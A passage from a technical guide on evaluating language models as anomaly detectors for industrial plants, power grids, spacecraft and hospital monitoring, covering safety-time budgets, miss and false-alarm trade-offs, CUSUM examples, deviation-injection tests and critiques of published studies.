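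No alarm that relies on a person could meet that limit, however accurate the model behind it, so this site needs a better automatic trip. Under HSE guidance on control systems, designers typically assume that an operator fails to take the right action on one demand in ten, or one in a hundred at best.

A language model might instead replace the high-level alarm, which is allowed to fail one time in ten. That allowance has to cover both the model and the operator, because the alarm layer fails if either of them does. If the model misses a share m of deviations and the operator fails to act correctly on a share h of the alarms, the layer fails with probability m + h − m × h.

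To keep the overall chance of failure at or below 10%, the model may miss 9.1% of deviations if the operator fails 1% of the time, and 5.3% if the operator fails 5% of the time. If the operator fails 10% of the time, the model may not miss any. Sensor and computer failures would reduce these allowances further. Chambers gives the high-level alarm no credit when the level gauge that feeds it has stuck, and a model that relied on that gauge should get none either.

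A developer who claims a larger risk reduction from the model faces stricter rules. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas* treats an alarm that reduces risk by a factor of up to 10 as a low-integrity safety function. Above that factor, the alarm and the operator's response count as a safety instrumented system, as an automatic trip does, and must meet the standard for such systems.

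Hospitals can do a similar calculation, though their figures will be rougher. Suppose that 200 patients a year deteriorate on a ward, that routine rounds catch 80% of the cases the monitor misses, and that a quarter of the rest suffer serious harm. A monitor that missed every case would lead to ten such injuries a year. If the hospital will accept one such injury every ten years, the monitor may miss at most 1% of deteriorations. Demonstrating a miss rate that low takes hundreds of test cases.

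Each type of deviation needs its own limit, because a detector can do well on average and still fail completely on one type. One of Blakely's detectors, which responds to how fast readings change, perfectly separated four kinds of disturbance from normal data on the real plant. But it did no better than chance when an attacker shifted readings by a constant amount, because that leaves the differences between successive readings unchanged.

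### The time budget

The time left for detection is what remains of the process safety time after the other steps:

time for detection = process safety time − human response − time for the correction to work − safety margin

Suppose the hydrogen valve in the OperAItor plant sticks and the pressure rises from 3.00 bar by 0.05 bar a minute, reaching the 4.00-bar interlock after 20 minutes. If the operator needs eight minutes to understand the alarm and open another outlet, and the pressure takes another four to stop rising, that leaves eight minutes for the wait for the next reading, the model's computation and any confirmation, before subtracting any safety margin. If the model runs only every ten minutes, all eight could pass before its first run after the valve sticks.

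Even 20 minutes may be too little time for an operator to respond to a safety alarm. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, cite the 2007 edition of EEMUA 191, which recommends allowing at least 20 to 30 minutes. EEMUA has since published a fourth edition (EEMUA, 2024), so designers should check the current figure. Akintoye and Harrow estimate the time available after an alarm by dividing the remaining margin by the rate of change, as the OperAItor software does.

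They applied this to a column that separates xylene, a petrochemical, and checked the estimates with a simulation. For the column's fuel-gas compressor, the alarm was set at 80 °C and the design limit was 120 °C. To leave 20 minutes between the two, the temperature could rise by no more than 2 °C a minute. In the simulation, the hazard arrived well before the recommended minimum time had passed in all three scenarios they describe: an overheating compressor, excess pressure in the column and a falling liquid level. They concluded that an operator alarm could not count as a safety layer for any of the three. A faster detector would not have changed this, because the human response alone takes longer than the time available.

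Their estimate starts at the alarm setting, but process safety time starts at the fault, so a designer also has to subtract the time the reading takes to reach the setting. An example in the refining magazine PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) includes this step. After a steam system loses its cooling spray, the pipe wall reaches its design temperature in 6 minutes 56 seconds. The steam takes 44 seconds to reach the trip setting, and the designers add a five-minute delay. That leaves the automatic protection 1 minute 12 seconds to act.

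A common rule of thumb is that a protective function should respond within half the process safety time. For this design, that limit is 3 minutes 28 seconds, and the response exceeds it if the deliberate delay is counted. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, regards the rule as a judgement about how cautious to be and questions its basis. Whether or not designers follow the rule, they should state their margin and the reason for it.

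Time limits differ greatly between settings. The grid figures below come from a 2014 policy statement by National Grid and *Fault Ride Through*, a set of slides on the British Grid Code. The cardiac limit comes from a US medical-device standard that *A contrastive learning approach for ICU false arrhythmia alarm reduction* cites. The entries for sepsis and home monitoring are illustrative calculations.

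| Setting | Time limit | Room for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Main protection on a 400 or 275 kV line | Faults typically clear in under 0.14 seconds | None |
| Back-up protection at 132 kV | Must operate within 2.4 seconds | None in practice |
| Cardiac monitor | Alarm within 10 seconds of the event starting | Very little |
| Process safety alarm | At least 20 to 30 minutes for the operator | Only the time beyond that |
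| Hourly sepsis check | A change can wait up to 60 minutes for the next check | Ample for computation, but the schedule adds 30 minutes on average |
| Patient at home | If harm follows in 120 minutes and a nurse needs 45 to arrive, 75 remain | Ample, if readings arrive regularly |

The 2.4-second limit exists because the switchgear can withstand the fault current for only three seconds. Even the one or two seconds that Kampourakis and colleagues reported per model call would use up most of that limit. A model could still help with the slower alarm for an overloaded line. On a sepsis ward, checking every 15 minutes instead of every hour would save far more time than a faster model would. But it would also require four times as many decisions, so the false-positive rate would have to be a quarter as high to keep the number of false alarms the same.

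### Trading one limit against another

Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more weak deviations and reports growing ones later. Waiting for confirmation has a similar effect. Suppose a detector flags 1% of normal readings and 90% of abnormal ones, and its errors on successive readings are independent. If it must flag two readings in a row before raising an alarm, false positives fall to 0.01%, but it catches only 81% of deviations that last exactly two readings and none that last one. A longer deviation gives it more chances, but the alarm may come later. In practice, a detector's errors tend to persist from one reading to the next, so false alarms would usually fall by less.

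A 2015 competition to suppress false heart-rhythm alarms illustrates the trade-off between false alarms, misses and delay. According to *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care*, the winning entries suppressed 88% of false alarms but also 8% of true ones. With 30 more seconds of data, they suppressed 80% of false alarms and only 1% of true ones. A monitor that must sound an alarm within ten seconds can't wait for that extra data, so the filter could only lower the alarm's priority afterwards.

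Slow drifts call for a different kind of rule. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) detector adds up small departures from normal until the total is large enough to matter. For each reading it takes the z-score, subtracts an allowance k and adds the result to a running total S, which cannot fall below zero:

S(new) = the larger of 0 and S(old) + z − k

The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold h. Suppose the reactor pressure from the three-sigma example, with its mean of 3.00 bar and standard deviation of 0.05, drifts upwards by 0.005 bar a minute. With one reading a minute, k = 0.5 and no noise, the total grows like this:

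| Minute | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure (bar) | 3.025 | 3.040 | 3.050 | 3.060 | 3.070 | 3.075 | 3.090 |
| z-score | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| S | 0 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 9.1 |

Without noise, this drift would not cross a three-sigma limit until minute 31. In practice, noise would push a reading over the limit by minute 19 just over half the time.

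The engineer now has to choose h. A standard approximation gives the false-alarm rate for normal readings that follow the bell curve and are independent of one another:

| Threshold h | False alarms | Alarm on the slow drift |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | About 4 a day | Minute 14 |
| 5 | About 3 every two days | Minute 15 |
| 8 | About 1 every two weeks | Minute 18 |

Raising h from 4 to 8 removes more than 98% of the false alarms and delays this alarm by four minutes. At this rate of drift the pressure would take 200 minutes to reach the interlock, so 8 is the better choice, but it would be a poor one if only 16 minutes were available for detection. The engineer would still have to measure the false-alarm rate on the plant's own data, because real readings a minute apart are rarely independent.

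Choosing the allowance k also involves a trade-off. If the pressure drifts up to 3.02 bar and stays there, its z-score is 0.4, below k, so without noise the total never grows and the detector misses the change. With k below 0.4, the detector would catch the change, but the total would also accumulate more ordinary noise.

### Why F1 and area under the curve hide the choice

Detectors with very different consequences can have the same overall score. A detector with 90% recall and 60% precision has an F1 of 0.72, and so does one with 60% recall and 90% precision, but the second misses four times as many deviations. F1 also doesn't account for delay unless the testers count late alarms as misses.

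F1 also changes with the share of windows that contain deviations. The detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have an F1 of 0.97 on a test set where half the windows contain deviations, but 0.02 at a plant where one window in 10,000 contains one.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) avoids that problem. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area equals the probability that a randomly chosen deviation scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case. But the AUC averages over every possible threshold, including those that would produce hundreds of false alarms a day. If the false-positive rate can be no higher than 0.1%, only the leftmost thousandth of the graph is usable. That strip contributes at most 0.001 to the area, so a detector could catch no deviations within the limit and still have an AUC above 0.99.

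Blakely's results on the real plant come close to this. When a simulated attack froze sensors at abnormal values, one of the two neural detectors had an AUC of 0.97. But with false positives limited to 0.1%, neither detector flagged more than about 10% of the affected readings at the severity level Blakely focuses on.

A more useful result would be the share of deviations of each type that trigger an alarm within the time limit while false alarms stay within the budget. Blakely's percentages don't quite provide this because they count individual readings. An hour-long disturbance contains 120 readings, so a detector that flags 10% of them might raise the alarm within minutes or only near the end.

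## Testing for missed deviations

Unlike a false alarm, a missed deviation usually leaves no record to check until harm follows. To measure misses, testers need recordings in which they know when each deviation begins. Real deviations are rare, so testers have to create most of them. The tests should include the kinds of deviation that language models are most likely to overlook.

### Why small and slow changes escape

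A model that reads telemetry as text receives digits rather than quantities. A change from 0.4271 to 0.5271 is a thousand times as large as a change from 0.4271 to 0.4272, but both replace one digit, and the usual training objective gives them equal weight. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MoMaTune*, measured the effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model. The larger change moved the model's internal representation of a record only about twice as far as the smaller one. After further training on numerical records, the ratio rose to almost 18, so the weakness is partly due to the model's training.

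Models also differ in how they split numbers into tokens. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models use one token per digit, while recent open GPT models have a separate token for every number of up to three digits. Under the second scheme, voltages of 0.999 and 1.001 differ by only 0.2%, but the only token they share is the decimal point. In controlled experiments, models did arithmetic better with one token per digit.

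Even a model that reads numbers perfectly needs a baseline to identify a deviation. If the mean reactor pressure is 3.00 bar, a reading of 3.12 bar is 2.4 standard deviations above it when the standard deviation is 0.05 bar, but 12 when it is 0.01 bar. The software has to supply the baseline, and one calculated from recent data can hide a slow drift. A pressure rising from 3.00 bar by 0.0005 bar a minute would reach the 4.00-bar interlock in 33 hours, but it would stay only about 0.015 bar above the average of the last hour, or 0.3 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 0.05 bar.

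The length of the window also affects whether a deviation can be detected. In ten seconds, the faster drift of 0.005 bar a minute from the CUSUM example moves the pressure by a sixtieth of a standard deviation, which no detector could separate from noise. Averaging over a long window can hide a short deviation. An offset of three standard deviations that lasts ten minutes moves a 24-hour average by only 0.02 standard deviations. If the software keeps only every sixteenth reading to fit the prompt, instead of averaging, it will drop a ten-reading spike entirely more than a third of the time.

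Some deviations are visible only across several sensors. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) contrasts web-traffic data, where anomalies are mostly sudden spikes or jumps, with server data, where several measurements usually change together or a deviation persists while each sensor looks normal. Suppose ten sensors vary independently and a fault raises each by one standard deviation. A three-sigma rule on each sensor would catch the fault in a single set of readings about 21% of the time. An engineer who knows the pattern to look for could add the ten z-scores and divide by √10 to get a combined z-score that averages 3.2 during the fault. A three-sigma rule on that score would catch the fault 56% of the time, with about a tenth as many false alarms.

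A language model would have to detect this kind of relationship from a list of numbers. Lyu and colleagues asked the same small Qwen model to fill in a missing measurement from the others in its record. The model's answer was within 10% of the true value about 11% of the time, compared with 21% for a program that always gave the median for that measurement.

A language model keeps no memory between calls unless the software provides one. If it receives only the last ten minutes of data every ten minutes, each batch may contain the same weak evidence of a deviation, and "normal" may be a reasonable answer every time. A CUSUM detector avoids this by carrying a running total forward. The simplest remedy is for ordinary software to keep such totals and include them in every prompt.

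### Reading numbers or running code

Many current models can also write a short program and run it on the data. As with any tool call, the arithmetic is reliable, but the model has to choose the right calculation. A program can search a full recording that is too long for a prompt, but it does not give the model a missing baseline or memory between calls.

Zumarraga, Steno and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRLM*, compared these approaches on artificial recordings of 16,000 to 131,000 readings, into which they had inserted spikes, level shifts, trends and other changes. In one task, the model had to mark where an anomaly began and ended. The score was the time covered by both the marked and the true interval, divided by the time covered by either. In another, it answered multiple-choice questions about whether an anomaly was present. The results for GPT-5.5 were:

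| How the model received the data | Locating the anomaly (overlap) | Recognising that there was one (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers as text | 0.096 | 0.886 |
| A chart | 0.329 | 1.000 |
| Code | 0.677 | 0.640 |
| Code and charts | 0.682 | 0.765 |
| Code, with further copies of the model examining parts of the recording | 0.656 | 0.937 |

Code made the model far better at locating anomalies but worse at recognising that one existed, which a monitor must do first. The second column rests on only 40 questions, so its smaller differences may be chance, but the drop from 1.000 to 0.640 is too large to dismiss. Someone who tested only location would have missed this drop and concluded that code was simply better.

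Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, found a similar pattern with older open models. On TimeSeriesExam, a multiple-choice test about patterns in data, gpt-oss-120b answered 65.3% of questions correctly from text, 70.4% with code and 78.0% with both. But on the anomaly questions, it answered 48.8% correctly with code alone and 54.8% from text alone. The overall comparison probably overstates the advantage of code, because more than a quarter of the model's text-only answers were cut off by a length limit.

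Many of the errors came from code that ran correctly. Rechtorík and colleagues used a language model to grade the answers, after checking its grades against their own on a small sample. The grader found an unsuitable method or threshold in about a quarter of the code-only answers. In one case, the model being tested tried to measure the period of a square wave by counting how often the signal changed sign, and overlooked a change in the pattern halfway through. In another, its code kept failing with syntax errors, so it guessed. A monitor that guesses "normal" after its code fails will miss deviations without staff noticing, so the surrounding software should report failed code to them as a fault.

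Engineers can reduce that risk by supplying tested tools instead of letting the model write its own. In *Detecting Time Series Anomalies Like an Expert*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 programs that calculate measures such as z-scores, CUSUM statistics and frequencies. Four copies of the model each looked for one family of anomalies, and another combined their findings. The system's F1 averaged 66.3% over three datasets, compared with 31.5% for SigLLM, which used the same model but relies mostly on the numbers themselves.

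Their results by type are more useful for judging misses. On 156 artificial cases, the copy responsible for each type found evidence of 90% of isolated outliers, 82% of lasting shifts and 97% of distorted patterns, but only 54% of changes in a regular cycle. The last figure comes from only 24 cases, and all four are rates of finding evidence, not of raising a final alarm. Even so, it would be sensible to also test a system of this kind on a pump whose normal rhythm changes.

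### The IEEE 14-bus study

In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Numeric Anomaly Detection in Power Systems*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a language model as a primary detector on a simulated power grid. They used the IEEE 14-bus system, a small standard grid model with 14 connection points, or buses, and hourly demand data from Texas. Each sample held 68 measurements of voltage, power entering or leaving each bus, and power flowing along the lines. To create a deviation, they changed three randomly chosen measurements by 15%.

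Liu and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from 2025. Their prompt described the grid and instructed the model to apply the three-sigma rule to each measurement and answer "anomaly" if any broke it. They first varied the numbers supplied with the rule. Then, using the version with z-scores alone, they either added worked examples or fine-tuned the model (trained it further on labelled samples). They also tested a deep-learning detector by itself and a hybrid in which the language model selected the most relevant measurements and the detector made the decision.

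The published percentages are consistent with 200 altered and 200 normal samples, which gives the counts in the last two columns:

| Method | Recall | Precision | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw values | 12.0% | 63.2% | 176 | 14 |
| Values, means and standard deviations | 56.5% | 52.1% | 87 | 104 |
| The same, plus z-scores | 79.5% | 57.6% | 41 | 117 |
| Z-scores alone | 64.5% | 89.6% | 71 | 15 |
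| Z-scores and two worked examples | 88.0% | 72.7% | 24 | 66 |
| Z-scores and more examples | 86.5% | 78.6% | 27 | 47 |
| Fine-tuned model | 99.0% | 72.3% | 2 | 76 |
| Deep-learning detector alone | 98.0% | 80.3% | 4 | 48 |
| Hybrid | 96.5% | 98.0% | 7 | 4 |

The 12.0% recall on raw values is mostly due to missing information. The prompt required the model to infer any missing means and standard deviations from the values provided, but each sample contained only one reading per sensor. A single line flow reading, for example, isn't enough to work out how much that flow normally varies.

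Fine-tuning raised the model's recall to 99.0%, but the model then flagged 76 of the 200 normal samples. Its recall therefore doesn't show that it is usable, since any detector can reach high recall by raising enough alarms. The hybrid had the best balance between misses and false alarms, though it missed three more deviations than the deep-learning detector alone. That may be a poor trade-off on a grid where a missed deviation could do much more damage than a false alarm.

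The paper doesn't report a score for the three-sigma rule alone. An ordinary program could apply the rule to the same samples in under a second, and without that result it is hard to tell why the model missed 71 deviations when it had the z-scores. The rule itself may miss them. If a line's flow averages 100 megawatts with a standard deviation of 30, a 15% change is half a standard deviation. For a voltage that varies by 1%, the same change is 15 standard deviations, and the rule would catch it. The rule's recall depends on which of these cases the random choice mostly produced.

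The other possibility is that the model failed to apply the rule, and the table shows that this happened at least some of the time. Three of the prompts contained either the z-scores or everything needed to calculate them, so the rule would flag the same samples in all three. The model flagged 217, 276 and 144 samples, so at most one of these totals, and possibly none, matches what the rule would give.

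The hybrid's results are also hard to interpret without a score for the rule. A line of code could also choose the measurements with the largest z-scores, but Liu and colleagues did not test the deep-learning detector with measurements chosen that way. The drop from 48 false alarms to 4 could come from the selection step itself rather than from the language model. A grid operator who reads this study as support for a similar product should ask the supplier for both missing results.

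The deviations were also all 15% changes to three measurements, so the study can't show how recall falls as deviations get smaller. In *GridAnchor*, Bahi and Masrur (2026) set the upper voltage limit on their simulated grid at 5% above the nominal level, so a simple fixed limit would catch any 15% rise from nominal. Each sample was a separate snapshot, which leaves out slow drift and time to detection.

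### Results on spacecraft data

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested models on time series with simulated faults in two instruments that a spacecraft uses to control its orientation, a star sensor and a gyroscope. In each simulation, both instruments worked normally for 1,500 seconds. Then, for 500 seconds, the readings from one of them froze, shifted by a fixed amount or drifted. Some tasks gave the model one signal and others gave it several.

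Liu and colleagues used two large open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, in two ways. In the direct method, the model picked out abnormal readings. In the prediction method, it forecast the next few readings and software compared the forecast with the actual readings. Accuracy was the share of windows that the model classified correctly. Half the test readings were abnormal, so guessing would score about 0.5.

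The prediction method reached an accuracy of about 0.7 with one signal. When there were several signals, neither model did much better than chance by either method, scoring between 0.41 and 0.57. The alarms were also scattered, and the longest unbroken run of alarms covered less than a tenth of a fault on average. Liu and colleagues found that the models often mistook ordinary fluctuations in the other signals for anomalies, which made real anomalies harder to detect.

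A short delay before the first alarm can also be misleading. In the tasks with several signals, the first alarm came after an average of 1.2 to 2.5 windows. A detector that flagged half of all windows at random would take two windows on average.

The short windows may have contributed to the poor results. For several signals, the models received only 10 or 20 readings at a time, covering 5 to 10 seconds of a drift that lasts 500 seconds. But window length can't fully explain the results, because a specialist detector with 15-second windows had an average F1 above 0.9 on the same tasks, compared with 0.57 at best for the language models. The detector had learned from normal recordings how the signals vary together, while the language models had no such training.

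Qwen3 did better on data from a real satellite fault in July 2022, when a failing gyroscope led to structural damage. It raised an alarm when the fault began, but also two false alarms earlier in the recording. Adding an example of normal data to the prompt eliminated the false alarms. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one event, and a fault serious enough to damage a satellite may be easier to detect than the smaller ones operators want to catch.

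### Charts and exam questions

Charts avoid the problem of digits, since a model can take in the shape of a curve at once. Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Tiny but Trusted*, using 740 charts that contained 759 anomalies. Grok-4-Fast found 31.9% of the anomalies and raised 837 false alarms, while LLaMA-4-Maverick found 58.2% and raised 1,128. Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with only 7 billion parameters on similar charts, and it found 75.9% with 223 false alarms.

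Even those recall figures come from lenient scoring. Zhou and colleagues counted an anomaly as found if the model's interval overlapped it at all, so a model could succeed by marking a long stretch of the chart. Grok-4-Fast's intervals matched the true ones poorly, with an overlap score of 3.3%.

Exam questions are a rougher test of whether models miss deviations. The original TimeSeriesExam, described in *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues, 2026), includes 129 questions about anomalies in short artificial series. GPT-4o answered 54% of these correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 59%, while both scored above 75% on recognising ordinary patterns. On new questions about real medical, financial and weather data, GPT-5 averaged 51.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. *ARFBench* (2026) uses recordings from 63 real software incidents at the monitoring company Datadog, and GPT-5 answered 62.7%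 of its questions correctly.

None of these percentages measures recall. A question may ask what type of anomaly a chart contains, which reveals that there is one. Models can also answer some questions from general features of the data. In the TimeRLM tests, a conventional detector had the best average on the multiple-choice questions but an overlap of only 0.16 when it had to locate the anomaly.

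Newer models have improved on some of these tasks. On the *ARFBench* questions about the properties of an anomaly, GPT-5.5 scored 61.4% with code and charts, and 51.6% when it read the numbers as text. *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026) covers two later models that write detectors as code. Across 16 datasets, the detectors from Opus 4.8 scored between 15 and 84 out of 100 on one accuracy measure, and those from GPT-5.6 Terra scored between 1 and 70. Because the scores vary so widely, a plant could learn very little from an average about how well a detector would work on its own sensors.

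The strongest models of late 2026 may well do better than any of these, particularly with good tools. But a stronger model still can't detect a drift from a ten-second window or calculate a standard deviation from one reading. A site therefore has to test the whole system, including the software that prepares the data, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model or that software.

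### Injecting deviations of graded size

The basic method is to take normal recordings, add deviations of known size and see which ones the system catches. Suppose x(t) is the recorded value at time t and σ is its normal standard deviation. The altered value is:

y(t) = x(t) + a × σ × g(t)

Here a is the size of the deviation in standard deviations, and g(t) sets its speed by rising from 0 to 1 over a chosen time. The deviation is a sudden offset if g jumps to 1 immediately, or a slow drift if g takes two hours to get there. For a frozen sensor, the tester repeats the last good reading.

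A full test would proceed as follows:

1. Choose normal recordings that cover start-up, full load, night shifts and other ordinary conditions, and have an engineer or clinician check them. Keep them separate from any data used to write the prompt or set the threshold.
2. Fix the threshold so that the system stays within the alarm budget on unaltered data.
3. Inject deviations of several sizes, such as 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 standard deviations, at several speeds and in different numbers of sensors. Start each one at a random time, so that some begin just after a scheduled call to the model.
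4. Run the complete system on each altered recording and on the unaltered original.
5. Count a deviation as caught only if the alarm comes within the time available for detection.
6. Plot recall against size, with a separate curve for each speed and number of sensors, and do the same for time to detection.

Bahi and Masrur used a similar scale to test a detector, not itself a language model, that checks the outputs of software agents on a simulated grid. Slow drifts reached 2, 4 or 8 times the normal spread, and other errors affected 1, 5 or 20 buses. The detector did well on average but missed most forecast errors at a single bus and most messages that repeated old but consistent values. Blakely also varied the severity of simulated attacks.

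The unaltered recordings matter because some alarms will coincide with a deviation by chance. A detector that flagged half of all windows at random would raise at least one alarm during 97% of deviations that lasted five windows. If the system raises an alarm at the same point in the unaltered recording, the injected deviation probably did not cause it.

Simple rules should go through the same test, so that there is something to compare the model with. For a sudden offset in a sensor that reports once a minute, with independent bell-curve noise, the expected results are:

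| Size of offset (standard deviations) | Three-sigma rule: alarm within 8 minutes | Three-sigma rule: average wait | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5): average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no deviation) | 2% | 370 minutes | 930 minutes |
| 0.5 | 5% | 155 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 1 | 17% | 44 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 2 | 75% | 6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 3 | 99.6% | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |

The three-sigma rule already catches every offset of three standard deviations, so a language model would add nothing by catching them too. It could only be useful for smaller offsets, and even there it would have to beat CUSUM, which needs almost no computation.

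The recall a model needs to pass depends on the maximum miss rate that the site set before testing. Engineers must also decide on the smallest deviation that needs a response. If the maximum miss rate is 5.3%, as in one version of the petrol-tank example, the model's recall should be at least 94.7% for deviations of that smallest size and for every larger size. Average recall over all sizes isn't enough, because the tester could raise it by adding more large deviations.

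If testers average the delay only over deviations that the system caught, a system can appear faster because it missed the ones that take longer to detect. One that catches 40% of drifts in three minutes would seem better than one that catches 95% in six. It is safer to count every miss as a delay longer than the time limit and report the median and the 90th percentile, meaning the delay within which the system caught 90% of deviations. If it caught fewer than 90% in time, the 90th percentile is "over the limit".

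Testing five deviation sizes, four speeds, three sensor counts and 50 starting times in every combination takes 3,000 runs. If each run needs 12 calls to a model that takes ten seconds to answer, the test takes 100 hours unless the calls run in parallel. Testers can save time by first trying a few cases at each size, then concentrating on the range of sizes where recall falls.

Small details in the altered data can make the test too easy. If a sensor reports two decimal places and the altered readings have six, a model that reads them as text may respond to the extra digits rather than the deviation. Testers should round the altered readings to the sensor's precision and keep them within its range.

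A harder problem is that real faults affect other readings. If the OperAItor plant's pressure sensor drifts downwards, for example, the controller responds to the low reading by partly closing the valve that vents hydrogen from the reactor. The actual pressure rises while the displayed pressure stays near 3.0 bar, so the sign of trouble is the valve's position. If a tester merely subtracts a drift from the recorded pressure, the model sees a falling pressure, an obvious clue that the real fault would never provide. Testing faults inside a control loop therefore requires a simulator that includes the controller, as in the spacecraft tests. On a ward, a clinician should check that the altered heart rate, breathing rate and blood oxygen make sense together.

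Artificial deviations can still be easier to find than real ones. On Zumarraga and colleagues' artificial recordings, GPT-5.5 with code reached overlap scores of about 0.66 to 0.68. On real heart and sleep recordings, the best score was 0.27. So a site should also replay every real deviation in its archives, even if it has only a few, and investigate each one the system misses.

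## Testing for false alarms

A system can catch every injected deviation by raising alarms almost all the time. In several published tests, language models came close to doing this, which is hard to tell from their headline scores. To measure false alarms, testers need long recordings of normal operation, including the parts that would look wrong to someone unfamiliar with the equipment.

### How normal readings become alarms

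Some normal readings are extreme. A ventilation fan may run at full speed only on the hottest afternoons, and a patient's heart rate climbs during physiotherapy. These readings come from different operating modes, and a detector that uses one baseline for all of them will both raise false alarms and miss real deviations.

Suppose a fan moves 200 units of air when idle and 1,000 at full cooling, which happens 5% of the time. The mean of all readings is 240 and the standard deviation is about 174, so every normal reading at full cooling has a z-score of 4.4 and sets off a false alarm under the three-sigma rule. If a blocked filter cuts the airflow at full cooling to 600, the z-score is only 2.1 and there is no alarm. A separate baseline for each mode would prevent both errors. A language model likewise needs either a baseline for the current mode or a description of what the equipment is doing.

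*TelecomTS* (Feng, Varvarigos and colleagues, 2025) tested models on data in which many extreme values were normal. The researchers built a small 5G network in a laboratory and recorded 18 measurements ten times a second while a phone streamed video and downloaded files. Some of the anomalies came from a radio jammer, and the researchers created others by altering the recordings to imitate known network faults. Each model had to decide whether a 12.8-second sample contained an anomaly. Of the scored samples, 80% were normal.

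The researchers ran each model twice, once with a plain question and once with a warning that the data is naturally erratic. They published precision and recall, which together with the 80:20 mix give the share of normal samples that each model flagged:

| Model | Plain question: anomalies flagged | Plain question: normal samples flagged | With warning: anomalies flagged | With warning: normal samples flagged |
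|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 61% | 73% |
| o4-mini | 100% | About 100% | 58% | 44% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84% | 94% | 86% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 43% | 47% | 36% |

With the plain question, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini flagged essentially every sample. The warning made GPT-4.1 flag fewer samples but did not help it pick out the anomalies, since it then flagged a larger share of the normal samples than of the anomalies. In one case, every model tested raised a false alarm when the phone began to send more data, as it does during streaming.

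These four models are old by late-2026 standards, but the task was possible. Mantis, a specialist detector trained on this data, flagged 80% of anomalies and 5% of normal samples. Part of its advantage came from information about the absolute size of each measurement. Without that information, it flagged about 15% of normal samples.

Models also tended to raise too many alarms in other tests. In *TSQueryBench* (2026), models asked to count the anomalies in a series usually counted too many. *Log Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models via Knowledge-Enriched Fusion* (2025) found that models without outside knowledge had high recall but very low precision on computer logs. Larger models were only slightly better, but adding information about the system to the prompt helped substantially.

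### The Hitachi study

Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLM-Based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis*, tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano, as primary detectors for a heating and cooling system. The team, from Hitachi's American research arm, wrote a simulator to produce hourly readings from nine sensors, including indoor and outdoor temperature, compressor power and airflow. Ten days of data contained refrigerant leaks, compressor faults and blocked filters, some overlapping.

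Each hour, a model received the last 24, 36 or 48 hours of readings and had to decide whether the latest hour was anomalous. The readings came as a table of raw values, summary statistics (such as the mean, range and trend) or both. Some prompts also included a sample of normal operation.

For comparison, Lee and colleagues wrote a simple rule that flags a window if any of four things happens:

- a reading falls below the normal minimum
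- a reading rises above the normal maximum
- the standard deviation is larger than in normal operation
- the averages of the window's two halves differ by more than two normal standard deviations.

The best results looked respectable and almost identical:

| Detector (36-hour window) | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, summary statistics | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
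| GPT-4.1-nano, summary statistics | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Rule | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The rule flagged every or nearly every window. Its recall was 1.00, so all of its errors were false alarms. An accuracy of 0.73 therefore means that false alarms made up 27% of all windows, and a precision of 0.73 means that they also made up 27% of flagged windows. Both can be true only if the rule flagged every window. Because the published figures are rounded, the share of windows flagged could be slightly lower, but it must be at least 95%.

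This could happen because each window is checked on nine sensors. If a normal window has an even chance of varying more than the normal standard deviation on each sensor, and the sensors vary independently, only one normal window in 512 would pass the check on all nine.

About 73% of the windows contained a fault, so a program that always answered "anomaly" would have a precision of 0.73, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.84. The two models scored almost the same, so their results show almost no ability to tell a faulty hour from a normal one. In a building with no faults, they would leave the alarm on nearly all the time.

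Ranking the settings by F1 also hid the only one that showed any sign of distinguishing faulty hours from normal ones. When GPT-4.1-nano received raw values and a raw sample of normal operation, it flagged 84% of faulty hours and about 76% of normal ones, but this setting tied for the lowest F1, 0.79. The test had only around 60 normal hours, so the gap between 84% and 76% could be chance.

Subtracting the false-positive rate from recall is a simple check that would have exposed the problem. The result is zero for any detector that flags everything, flags nothing or guesses at random, and one for a perfect detector. The settings with the highest F1 get close to zero on this measure, and Mantis gets about 0.75 on the 5G data.

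### The airflow spike and the wording of the question

In one published false alarm, airflow had risen to 1,000. The model described this as well above the previous maximum, even though it correctly gave that maximum as 1,000. It also cited above-median compressor power and cooling output, and concluded that a sensor malfunction or an operational fault was likely. All three readings are high when a working system runs on a hot day, and Lee and colleagues point out that an expert would recognise the spike as normal at times of high demand.

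Two changes would probably have prevented this alarm. Ordinary code could compare the reading with the maximum, and the prompt could state how much cooling the building needed at the time. Supplying data from normal operation alone did not consistently help in this study. Such data shows which values occur, but the model still has to work out when to expect them.

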